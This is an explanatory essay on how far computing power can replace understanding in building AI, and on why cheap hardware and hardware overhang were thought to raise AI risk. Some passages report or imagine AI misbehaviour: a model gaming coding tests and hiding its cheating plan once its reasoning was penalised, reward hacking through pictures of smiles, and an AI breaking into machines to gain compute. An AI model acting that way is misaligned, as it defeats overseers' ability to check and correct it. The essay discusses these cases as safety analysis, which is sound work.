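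Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues later built an approximation that ran on ordinary computers and learned tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man from rewards alone. They reduced the computation by deciding in advance which explanations to consider, replacing the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that they could compute quickly.

### Simulated evolution

A brute-force method replaces understanding with large amounts of computation, and evolution is the only such method known to have produced human intelligence. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines an argument, used by both Moravec and Chalmers, that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too. Moravec compared this to early aviation, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that things heavier than air can fly.

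In one version, this is only a reason to think that the problem cannot be extremely hard. In another, the claim is that people will soon have enough computing power to rerun the process. A computer would generate many variants of a simulated brain, test them, keep the best and vary those again. The programmers would have to recognise intelligent behaviour but would not need to know how to produce it.

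To estimate the cost, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. There are about 10^19 insects alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24, and they multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a computer that had to finish in one year would need to run a billion times faster than life:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (operations per neuron per second).

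The last term depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Each second of simulated time takes about 1,000 operations for a very simple model of a neuron, 1.2 million for one with realistic electrical behaviour, and about 10^10 for the most detailed models they considered. That puts the upper end at 10^44 operations per second. They gave the lower end as 10^31, but their inputs come to about 10^34, because even the coarsest models they mention need about one operation per neuron per second. Cotra's later evolution anchor of 10^41 total operations would require about 3 × 10^33 operations per second if spread over a year.

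The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 floating-point operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that computing power grows tenfold every 6.7 years, so even their lowest estimate, 10^31, was a century away, and their highest, 10^44, was almost two centuries away. Bostrom repeated this range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Supercomputers passed 10^18 in 2022, an advance of two of the fifteen orders of magnitude between the K computer and the lowest estimate.

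Programmers could do much better than evolution did. They would not have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. Natural selection favors survival rather than intelligence as such, so much of evolution went into other things, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. A programmer could instead set a series of steadily harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much these advantages would reduce the computing power needed. The reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that it would be enough.

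Their figure also left out the computing power needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. An abstract world of puzzles and games would need little, and they thought it might even work better than a copy of nature. A physically realistic world would need an enormous amount more. Letting the creatures control real robots would avoid simulating a world, but evolution could then run no faster than real life, and important steps might take millions of years.

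Reducing the computation that simulated evolution needs takes understanding. Someone who knows how to design the tests, or which parts of biology to leave out, has already learned something about where intelligence comes from. Each tenfold reduction is equivalent to about 3.3 doublings of computing power, so a reduction of 10 orders of magnitude would be equivalent to about 33. Simulated evolution therefore covers methods that need different amounts of insight. The version that needs almost none takes too much computation to run, and nobody knows how much insight the feasible versions need.

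### The planet where evolution succeeded

The calculation also assumes that rerunning evolution would probably produce intelligence again. The fact that evolution produced it on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000, that planet's inhabitants would look back and find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it evolved on nearly every such planet. If intelligence is that rare, programmers might have to simulate a vast number of planets to produce it once.

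Whether our existence counts as evidence depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from the fact that one is an observer. Shulman and Bostrom explained the two main answers with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all actual observers. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

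The objection carries little weight for someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption. On that assumption, intelligence almost certainly evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. But this conclusion barely depends on biology. Shulman and Bostrom noted that such a person should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence evolves easily, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. That is a reason to be suspicious of the assumption, or at least of using it here.

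Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we cannot infer from our own existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so they looked for facts that observers would not be bound to find. Every intelligent species must find that intelligence evolved once, but it need not find that anything similar evolved a second time. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. Evolving a fairly intelligent animal from one with a simple nervous system is therefore probably not the hard part, unless the common ancestor already had some lucky feature that made it possible. It may also be that an octopus's kind of intelligence cannot develop into ours,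 just as a chess program cannot develop into a general AI.

The timing of evolution provides some evidence as well. Suppose intelligence required n hard steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all n happen within the habitable period T, the chance that they are complete by time t is

(t/T)^n.

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, (4.5/5.6)^7 is about 0.22, so roughly a fifth of such planets would have got as far as Earth this early. With twenty steps, it would be about 1%. Human intelligence therefore probably did not depend on hundreds of hard steps, and at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the formula limits only the number of hard steps, so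 a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would still fit the dates.

The physicist Brandon Carter, who devised this model, thought the dates suggested that intelligence was rare. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than it did here, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if the usual time were close to the lifetime of a habitable planet, so the usual time is probably far longer.

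Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not refute it. Some of the hardest steps in evolution may also be irrelevant to AI. The origin of life could have been an extremely unlikely accident, but programmers who start with simulated neurons can skip it. The amount of computing needed is the more certain obstacle to rerunning evolution.

### Copying a brain

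Whole brain emulation requires much less computation, because it copies a brain that already exists. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that people could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. They would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part responds to its neighbours from one moment to the next. Similarly, someone can write software that imitates an old computer chip, and run the chip's programs on it, without knowing how those programs work.

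The roadmap distinguished eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a brain. The computing power required rises steeply as the detail increases:

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Computing power for a human brain in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 ops |
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its connections | 10^18 ops |
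| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion concentrations within each neuron | 10^22 ops |
| Metabolism | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 ops |
| Single molecules | The positions of individual molecules | 10^43 ops |

Less detailed models of the brain need less computing power but more understanding. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, while the electrical behaviour of a cell membrane is complicated, and what a whole region of the brain computes is more complicated still. Most people at the workshop expected the right level of detail to lie between spiking networks and metabolism. A model at the spiking level needs ten million times less computing power than one at the metabolic level, a difference of about 23 doublings. To build the simpler model, neuroscientists would have to learn which chemistry they can ignore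 and how to summarise its effects. Of the three extreme cases, this one comes closest to showing how much computing power understanding can replace.

Emulation still requires some insight. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that there is a scale below which the details stop mattering, just as an engineer can describe a computer in bits without tracking every electric current. If the brain is like a turbulent fluid, where small disturbances affect the large-scale flow, there may be no such scale, and without one emulation would not be feasible. Researchers also have to model each type of cell and synapse correctly, infer its properties from a scan of dead tissue, and know enough about normal brain activity to tell whether the copy works. This is hard, but much of it is routine work on a problem that people can define.

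Computing power cannot make up for a missing brain scan. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, about as many as in a human brain, on 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. To save memory, the program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them, so the model was as large as a human brain but did not reproduce any particular brain's wiring. A machine millions of times faster would have run the model in real time, but this would not have brought researchers any closer to emulating a person.

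Insects provide a better test, because the hardware to simulate their brains was available early. Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that modest computer clusters could already simulate the brain of an ant or a fruit fly. Researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain only in 2024, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what an emulation needs. For at least sixteen years, then, the obstacle was a lack of biological data. More computing power would have helped process the images, but researchers would still have needed microscopes to produce them.

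### Yudkowsky's bird and the 747

Yudkowsky doubted that emulation would come first. In his 2006 chapter, he considered a plan that some people found reassuring, in which scientists scan human beings into computers and make them steadily smarter before anyone builds an AI. He replied that a computer must be far more powerful than a brain to imitate every relevant accident of the brain's biology. Before scanners were good enough for emulation, researchers would also have spent years trying to understand neural circuits from detailed scans. He argued that by the time anyone could emulate a person, people would have overwhelmingly more computing power than AI requires, and probably much better cognitive science.

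He compared the plan to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747. That might be possible, but it would be easier to build the 747 and then use it to upgrade the bird. Enlarging the bird successfully would require an understanding of aerodynamics, and anyone who had that understanding wouldn't need the bird to build a 747.

The comparison works well against the plan to upgrade people, since an engineer who wants to improve a mind has to know what its parts do, but it works less well against plain copying. A perfect copy of a bird would fly even if its maker knew no aerodynamics, and an emulation of an ordinary scientist would already be a human-level AI. Against copying, Yudkowsky has to claim that spare computing power and detailed pictures would be enough for someone to build AI another way, which is close to the strong trade-off claim. Someone who believes in a severe insight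 bottleneck can reply that researchers might have both and still not know how intelligence works, which is when emulation would be most useful.

Yudkowsky's ordering has held up so far. Language models can do a good deal of skilled intellectual work, and nobody is close to emulating a human brain. But developers did not build these models by studying brain scans, so the outcome only weakly supports his reasons.

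### Where a doubling would matter

Most plausible ways of building AI lie between these extremes and combine some understanding with some search. Even with these methods, a doubling of computing power may achieve nothing. If the only method people know how to use requires 10^25 ops and they have 10^18, they will not be able to build AI until the 24th doubling.

A forecaster does not know where that step is, which makes the strong claim more reasonable than it first looks. Suppose someone thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^18 and 10^44 ops on a logarithmic scale. That range contains about 86 doublings, so each has a little over a 1% chance of being the one that matters. Someone confident that the threshold lies between 10^18 and 10^25 should give each doubling about 4%. Both can expect every doubling to help a little, and also expect to find afterwards that nearly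 all of them made no difference.

In practice, extra hardware helps most with methods that already work on small problems and improve steadily as they grow, such as Moravec's print-reading programs, which could learn from examples once computers were fast enough. It helps least when the computation required rises exponentially, as in AIXItl, or when something other than hardware is missing, as in Izhikevich's simulation.

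### Whether training a neural network is brute force

Training a large neural network looks like a middle case. Developers choose the network's design, the data and a goal, such as predicting the next word of a text. The computer then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its errors, and slightly adjusts billions of parameters to reduce those errors. The developers know how they produced the finished network, but in general they can't explain how it translates a sentence or solves an equation. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work that out.

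Yudkowsky did not think that ignorance of how a system worked would necessarily stop researchers from building AI, though he didn't admire that approach. He likened the early belief that layered networks would turn out intelligent to alchemy, because the believers could not say why the networks would be intelligent. But he also warned that researchers might arrive at AI by gradually accumulating working algorithms, without deeply understanding how the combined system worked.

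In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers had tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs, he wrote, but general methods of search and learning that made better use of growing computing power eventually outperformed them. If that pattern extends to intelligence as a whole, the strong claim that computing power can replace understanding is broadly right.

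There is a good case against calling neural network training brute force, because it relies on an insight about how to adjust the parameters. A developer who could only test networks would have to change one parameter at a time and rerun the network to see whether the error fell. For a network with 100 billion parameters, finding the best direction for a single small adjustment would take 100 billion runs. Backpropagation, which uses calculus to trace the error back through the network, finds it with about as much computation as three runs. This reduces the computation by a factor of about 3 × 10^10, equivalent to 35 doublings of hardware. Simulated evolution doesn't calculate this direction and has only the success or failure of whole variants to go on.

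The design of the network also contains knowledge, as the Transformer's large advantage over the LSTM shows. The training text, itself a product of human intelligence, records arguments, proofs and working programs that people spent centuries developing, whereas evolution began with nothing comparable. The trade-off claim includes only computing power and the builders' understanding, but this method also draws on the understanding of everyone who wrote the text.

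The builders of an AI system can understand the process that finds a mechanism without understanding the mechanism it finds. Developers of neural networks, for example, know a lot about training and little about the mechanisms it produces. Hardware has let them do without a theory of how to translate or prove theorems, but they still need to know how to train a network. AIXItl and the crudest form of simulated evolution would do without much of that knowledge too, which is why they would need so much more computing power.

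For networks of this kind, a doubling of training compute adds about 0.12 units (0.168 × ln 2) on Ho and colleagues' scale of model capability, while better algorithms and data add about 0.30 units a year. A doubling therefore raises capability about as much as five months of improvement in algorithms and data. Given the margins of error on their estimate, the equivalent could be as little as two months or much more than five.

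So the strong claim seems roughly true for the abilities language models already have, since developers with more computing power could have produced those abilities with less refined methods. Whether it holds all the way to human-level AI depends on whether LeCun or the developers of language models are right. If LeCun is right that these models lack something that no amount of computing power can supply, further doublings will improve them without reducing the understanding people need to build a human-level AI.

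## Why cheap hardware was thought to favour unsafe AI

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, written in 2006 and published two years later, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that cheaper computing power makes AI easier to build but no easier to make safe. He worried that people could build a capable system without knowing how it works. The success of neural networks has since shown that a company can do this.

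He called safe AI "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are reliably good for people and stay that way as it improves itself. He could accept researchers succeeding at both AI and Friendliness, or failing at both. He feared they would succeed at AI but fail at Friendliness, and he thought Moore's law made this more likely. He therefore considered extra computing power harmful on balance.

Let U(C) again be the least understanding that people need to build human-level AI with computing power C, and let F be the understanding they need to make it Friendly. Builders with understanding u are dangerous when

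U(C) ≤ u < F.

Let U(C) be the understanding needed to build an AI with computing power C, and F the understanding needed to make it safe. People whose understanding falls between the two know enough to build an AI but not enough to make it safe. As computers improve, U(C) falls, and if F stays the same, more people end up in this gap. People's understanding also grows over time, so researchers are racing to reach F before computing power brings U(C) down to what they already know. Slower chips would give them longer. The argument fails if extra computation lowers F as quickly as U(C), because cheap hardware would then no longer widen the gap.

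### Moore's Law of Mad Science

Yudkowsky turned the argument into a joke he called "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the lowest IQ that would let someone destroy the world falls by a point every year and a half.

He was serious about the direction, but he had not calculated the figure of one point. IQ is also a poor measure of how well researchers understand minds, which is the chapter's subject. A clever person would still need money, data and probably colleagues.

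Even a slow decline in the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world can matter a lot. At one point every eighteen months, the minimum would fall from 160 to 145 in 22.5 years. By the usual convention for IQ scores, about one person in 32,000 scores above 160 and one in 740 above 145, so the number of people clever enough to destroy the world would grow about 43-fold.

Yudkowsky was mainly worried about well-meaning people, so the term "mad scientist" is misleading. In the disaster he described, researchers build an AI they do not understand and believe, without good reason, that it will be friendly. He compared them to the first communists, who sincerely expected to improve workers' lives. Researchers who knew they couldn't make an AI safe would be less dangerous, since they might decide not to switch it on.

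### Methods that nobody can see into

Yudkowsky expected brute force to favour methods that were unsuited to Friendly AI. He criticised neural networks because users cannot tell how the networks reach a decision. He also criticised evolutionary programming, which develops computer programs through simulated evolution. The resulting code usually does what the user asked under test conditions, but it may also do something else. Yudkowsky thought this was too unreliable for a Friendly AI, which would have to rewrite itself many times while preserving its goals exactly.

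He illustrated the problem with a story he said might be apocryphal. Researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake, but when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their own test missed the error because its photographs had the same difference in weather.

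Yudkowsky thought the same thing could happen with an AI's goals. Suppose programmers reward an AI whenever a neural network recognises a smiling human face. While the AI is weak, it can earn the reward only by pleasing people. Once it is far more powerful than its programmers, it might earn more reward by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. The programmers would see no problem in their tests until they could no longer correct the AI.

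He also feared that the field would perfect powerful techniques that were unsuitable for Friendly AI, and that anyone who wanted to build it would have to redo thirty years of work. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which programmers had to repair old software at great expense because its designers had not planned for the year 2000.

Developers did go on to build the leading systems from neural networks, and some of those systems have learned to satisfy a test instead of doing the task. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that, during training to write programs, found ways to make the tests pass without solving the problems. On the other hand, language models have learned a lot about human intentions from human writing and can usually interpret what a user means, which Yudkowsky had called a major technical challenge. However, a model that can identify what people want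 will not necessarily pursue it, and good behaviour in present models is limited evidence about much more capable ones.

Opacity is also only one source of danger. It makes honest mistakes harder to catch, but a malicious group could do great harm even with a system it understood perfectly. And an emulation of a kind and sensible person might be fairly safe even if nobody understood how it worked.

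### Whether computation can help with safety

Yudkowsky stated a weaker and a stronger version of this premise. In one passage he saw "no obvious reason" why more computing power would help make AI Friendly, and in another he wrote that it "doesn't help at all". The weaker version was reasonable in 2006, when almost nobody was working on the problem and there were no experiments that faster computers could speed up.

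The stronger statement fits poorly with another part of the chapter, where Yudkowsky described how engineers prove that a chip with 155 million transistors will work as designed. A person chooses the next intermediate result, a program searches for a proof of it, and a simpler program checks every step. He suggested that an AI might combine similar abilities to verify changes to its own code. Faster computers help with the search, but only modestly, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

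Neural networks have led to other safety work that uses a lot of computation. In 2024 Anthropic trained additional networks to pick out recurring patterns inside one of its Claude models, and found millions that corresponded to recognisable ideas, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Its researchers said that finding all the patterns this way would take far more computation than training the model had. More computing power would therefore make the model easier to understand. Anthropic's work on automated safety research, as of August 2026, also counts against the premise. If AI systems can do part of the research, a company can get more safety work done simply by using more computing power.

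The same computing power can also make models more capable, and progress in capability is easier to measure than progress in safety. A programming test gives a score within minutes, but a safety method can seem to work because it has taught the model to hide a fault. When the OpenAI researchers penalised their model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan.

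So Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that computing power cannot help with safety at all, but he may still be right that it helps more with building AI. How much it helps each depends partly on how companies divide their computing power between the two. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that a team working on the control of superhuman AI would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but it dissolved the team within a year.

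### Who gains from cheaper computing power

The remaining premise is that less able or less careful builders gain the most from cheap hardware. Suppose a strong team already understands enough to build AI and a weaker one does not quite. Reducing the understanding required makes little difference to the strong team, but it allows the weaker one to build AI too. Yudkowsky imagined a responsible international consortium that develops molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, and prevents every direct danger from it. In his scenario, tiny, extremely powerful computers still become widely available, perhaps because they look like one of the safest products, and somebody uses them to build an unsafe AI by brute force.

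More builders also mean more chances of a catastrophe. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing one, five builders together have about a 5% chance and a hundred have about 63%. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs is bound to turn up eventually. Builders copy one another's methods and safeguards, so their chances would not really be independent, but a policy that works only if every builder is careful still becomes harder to sustain as their number grows.

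This premise has held up badly at the frontier. The companies with the most capable models spend billions of dollars, and no lone programmer has come close to matching them. The method that worked keeps improving with more computation, so cheaper computing helps the richest companies build better models too. Yudkowsky also made a prediction that fits this record much better than his joke does. He doubted that AI would be easy when somebody finally built it, because he expected some groups to make a tremendous effort as soon as success was possible at all.

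The premise is better supported for capabilities that already exist. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Training has become cheaper too. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model about as good as GPT-2 for roughly $73. He estimated that OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000. The cost therefore fell almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At the same rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in seven and a half years.

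Moore's law explains only part of the fall in GPT-2's training cost. If the price of computing had halved every two years, that cost would have fallen about elevenfold, which leaves a factor of about 50 for better methods, software and data. New ideas, especially published ones, therefore also make it easier for careless people to build AI.

Many latecomers don't need to train a model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Anyone who downloads a model can also change it. In 2023 a small group of researchers removed most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Academics also use open models to study safety, so careful people benefit from them too. But a safeguard that only the leading companies apply may protect the public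 for just a few months after a dangerous capability first appears.

### Bostrom's list

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether faster progress in hardware would be good or bad overall. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary written for an online reading group, lists the effects he considered:

- AI arrives sooner, which is probably bad because people have less time to prepare.
- Builders need less understanding and are more likely to use brute force, which probably makes AI more dangerous.
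- There is more hardware overhang, or computing power beyond what the first human-level AI needs, and so a faster intelligence explosion. People have less chance to respond, and it is harder to limit how much hardware an AI can obtain.
- Small projects have a better chance of getting there first, and they are less likely to care about safety.
- A faster explosion makes a "singleton" more likely, meaning a single power able to make decisions for the whole world. Bostrom counted this as an advantage, since rival powers might be unable to cooperate.
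- Computers have indirect benefits. The internet, for example, helped people who worried about AI to find one another. Bostrom suspected that existing hardware was already good enough for most of this.

He concluded that faster hardware was probably bad from what he called an impersonal perspective, which also counts the lives of people who might exist in the future. Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to hurry, because most of them will die within a century unless new technology saves them. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. If a Friendly AI would quickly end these deaths, such a person should accept a year's delay only if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by at least 0.75 percentage points. *Superintelligence 27* adds that this person should become more cautious once there is a reasonable chance of greatly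 extending life by other means.

Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the same summary, thought Bostrom was probably right about hardware but disputed some of his reasons. Bostrom had assumed that waiting for AI is fairly safe. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, a twenty-year delay adds a risk of about 2%, and it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. Amodei argued that the risk of waiting might be much higher. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation, so some step between the birth of a star and the spread of a civilisation through space must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, something will probably stop us too. The cause is unlikely to be the sort of AI that Bostrom feared, since such an AI would spread through space and we would see others like it. This is weak evidence,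 because the hard step may be behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, and an AI could also destroy its makers without leaving its planet.

Amodei also doubted that anyone can tell when there is enough hardware. People in the 1800s probably thought they had enough machines, and people in the 1960s may have thought they had plenty of computing power. These examples are a fair reason not to dismiss benefits that nobody has imagined yet, but they don't show how large those benefits would be.

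### Proposals to slow the chips

Although Yudkowsky considered faster hardware harmful, he did not campaign to slow it down. He wrote that restrictions on supercomputers would be of doubtful benefit and that AI researchers would fight them fiercely, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He would not have put much effort into opposing them either, because he didn't expect the people building Friendly AI to need supercomputers. He contrasted computers with plutonium and enriched uranium, which governments can guard. By 2006 there were computers in watches and dishwashers, and he thought that only a lack of knowledge was preventing dangerous AI.

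In 2012 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen described chip factories as a more practical target in *Slowing Moore's Law*. He was concerned about whole brain emulation, which needs enormous computing power. Further growth in computing power depends on mass-producing cheap processors in ever more advanced factories. He argued that governments could delay emulation by regulating these factories worldwide, because they are very expensive and few companies can build them. He thought the factories were vulnerable to states but not to terrorists.

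Emulation is a favourable case for the proposal because it depends heavily on hardware. Getting from the 10^16 ops of the leading supercomputers of 2012 to the 10^22 that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for an electrically realistic brain takes about twenty doublings. That is thirty years at one doubling every eighteen months, but sixty if regulation stretches each doubling to three years. If a form of AI needed only a new idea and existing hardware was already sufficient, slower chips would delay it only by slowing the experiments that might lead to the idea.

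When Gwern posted the essay on the forum Hacker News in October 2013, one commenter complained that it took the danger of emulations for granted and confused the computing power needed to run a brain with the imaging technology needed to scan one. The point about scanning is good, since slowing chip progress would do little to delay emulations if scanners are further behind.

Other critics thought that governments would never agree, and that China, for example, would go ahead with its own factories whatever other countries decided. A defender of the proposal replied that people had once wrongly expected almost every country to acquire nuclear weapons within decades, and that advanced chips are even harder to make. But governments would give up far more by forgoing better chips, because every industry wants them and nuclear weapons bring in no revenue.

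Governments eventually began using chips as a means of control. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors in large, visible buildings, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Gwern had identified the weak point correctly, but the American government wanted to stay ahead of a rival rather than slow the whole world down. Yudkowsky has moved much further and, according to the encyclopaedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, came to support a moratorium that governments would enforce by military action if necessary, such as an airstrike on a "rogue datacenter".

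The European Union uses computation to decide which models to regulate more strictly. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. As methods improve, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models with a given capability. If the computation needed for that capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated with wide margins of error, matching a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about 3 × 10^23 in two years, far below the threshold.

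## Why a late insight was expected to bring a faster arrival

Several thinkers who believed human-level AI depended on a missing insight concluded that a long wait was a reason for concern, even though it would give people time to prepare. Computers would keep improving while researchers looked for the insight, so whoever found it would have far more computing power than one AI needs and could run thousands of copies on the first day.

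### Where the idea of an overhang came from

Hardware overhang is existing computing power beyond what the first human-level AI needs, which lets the AI's owners immediately copy it or run it faster. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with a case where the software comes before cheap hardware, so the first powerful AI is very expensive to run and stays rare until the price of computing falls.

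Shulman made the argument in November 2008 without using the term. He was writing a guest post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, for a long blog debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He imagined a company that can emulate its own engineers for less than it costs to employ them. To do more research, it no longer needs to find experts, only computers. Let s be the research done so far, in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Better software raises e, so e depends on s:

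ds/dt = h × e(s).

Shulman thought that with a small h, diminishing returns might absorb each improvement, while with a large one the feedback would cause an intelligence explosion. His equation supports only the narrower claim that multiplying h by ten makes everything happen ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve. Whether progress accelerates depends on how steeply e rises with s. The speed still matters a great deal, since a change that takes twenty years on one machine would take two on a machine ten times as large.

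The term "hardware overhang" appeared the next month, perhaps for the first time, in Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*. He noted that processors then ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second. Nobody knew how to use those processors for thinking, so getting AI right could suddenly move high-grade thought onto much faster hardware. He called this a "subtler sort of hardware overhang" than the computing power an AI could gain by taking over other people's computers.

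Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need fifty years to finish the improvements it has in mind, and that breaks into poorly defended machines across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. This case is separate from the argument about a late insight, because it could happen however early the AI arrived. It depends on how good the AI is at breaking in and how well people guard their machines. Yudkowsky also mentioned data that people have gathered but failed to use well. An AI that learned more from the same data would gain knowledge rather than more copies of itself, and cheaper chips would not by themselves increase the supply of such data.

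In the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that by the time the AI software existed, there might be "a glut of hardware" on which to run many copies at high speed. They gave no figures and used the point to support their claim that an intelligence explosion might be sudden. Salamon (2011) listed a similar point first among four reasons to expect a rapid transition. In 2012 she and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, called it "computing overhang". Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) used the same name in *Why We Need Friendly AI* and added that the AIs could quickly outnumber people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, brought the idea to a much larger audience.

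### Soft if early, sharp if late

Shulman and Sandberg gave the argument its fullest form in their 2010 talk. As Sandberg tells it in *Why early singularities are softer*, it runs:

1. An AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the fast hardware available to it, which can make it quicker, smarter or more numerous.
2. More effective intelligence produces a bigger and faster intelligence explosion.
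3. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will arrive when a leading project can barely afford to run it. There will be little computing power left for copies, so growth will at first be limited to the pace of Moore's law or whatever replaces it.
4. If software is the obstacle, hardware will have kept improving long after it passed the human level. The finished program will have room for many copies at once.
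5. So an early arrival will be gradual at the start, and a late one will be sharp.

Sandberg concluded that it looked "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". This is awkward for sceptics like Lanier and Hofstadter, because the more confident they are that software will hold AI back for decades, the more abruptly they should expect it to arrive if they are wrong that it never will.

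Suppose a project has a fixed budget, and the computing power it buys doubles every eighteen months. If the idea comes when the project can just afford to run one copy of the AI at human speed, it has one artificial researcher. If the idea comes fifteen years later, the project can afford about a thousand copies (2^10), and if it comes thirty years later, about a million (2^20).

| Arrival of the idea | Copies, if capacity doubles every 18 months | Copies, if capacity doubles every two years |
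|---|---|---|
| When one copy is just affordable | 1 | 1 |
| 15 years later | About 1,000 | About 180 |
| 30 years later | About 1 million | About 33,000 |

A thousand copies of an AI running around the clock would work as many hours as about 4,000 people with forty-hour weeks. A million copies would far outnumber all the AI researchers of 2010.

This argument assumes a fixed budget, but a project that had just built the first human-level AI could attract a lot of money. If its computing budget rose from $100 million to $100 billion, and it could get enough chips, it would have a thousand copies without waiting fifteen years. An early arrival would therefore be soft only if the first project were already near the limit of what anyone could afford. Sandberg assumed that it would be, with the project running on the future counterpart of a top supercomputer or of Google's servers.

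The first premise also equates different things. A thousand copies of a mind are not the same as one mind that is a thousand times faster, and neither is necessarily smarter than the original. Even Yudkowsky, who expected a very fast intelligence explosion, made this point in *Hard Takeoff*, where he noted that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees do not equal one human.

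### Why a sudden arrival seemed more dangerous

A gradual arrival gives people warning, because they can watch the price fall. Suppose the first human-level AI costs $100 million a year to run, and that the cost halves every eighteen months. It will take about fifteen years to reach $100,000 a year, roughly what a skilled worker costs. During that time, governments and safety researchers can study the few expensive AIs that exist. With a fifteen-year overhang, the AI costs $100,000 a year from the start. Most people will also have learned to ignore the subject after decades of disappointment, which is why Sandberg expected most societies to be unprepared.

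A sharp arrival would also leave less time for safety work. Researchers can do some of it in advance, but they learn most from testing a real system, and they would have less time to test a human-level AI before a stronger one existed. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group summary by Katja Grace, reports that Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In a fast transition, people would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. Some of the copies could work on safety too, but their owners would first need a reason to trust the results.

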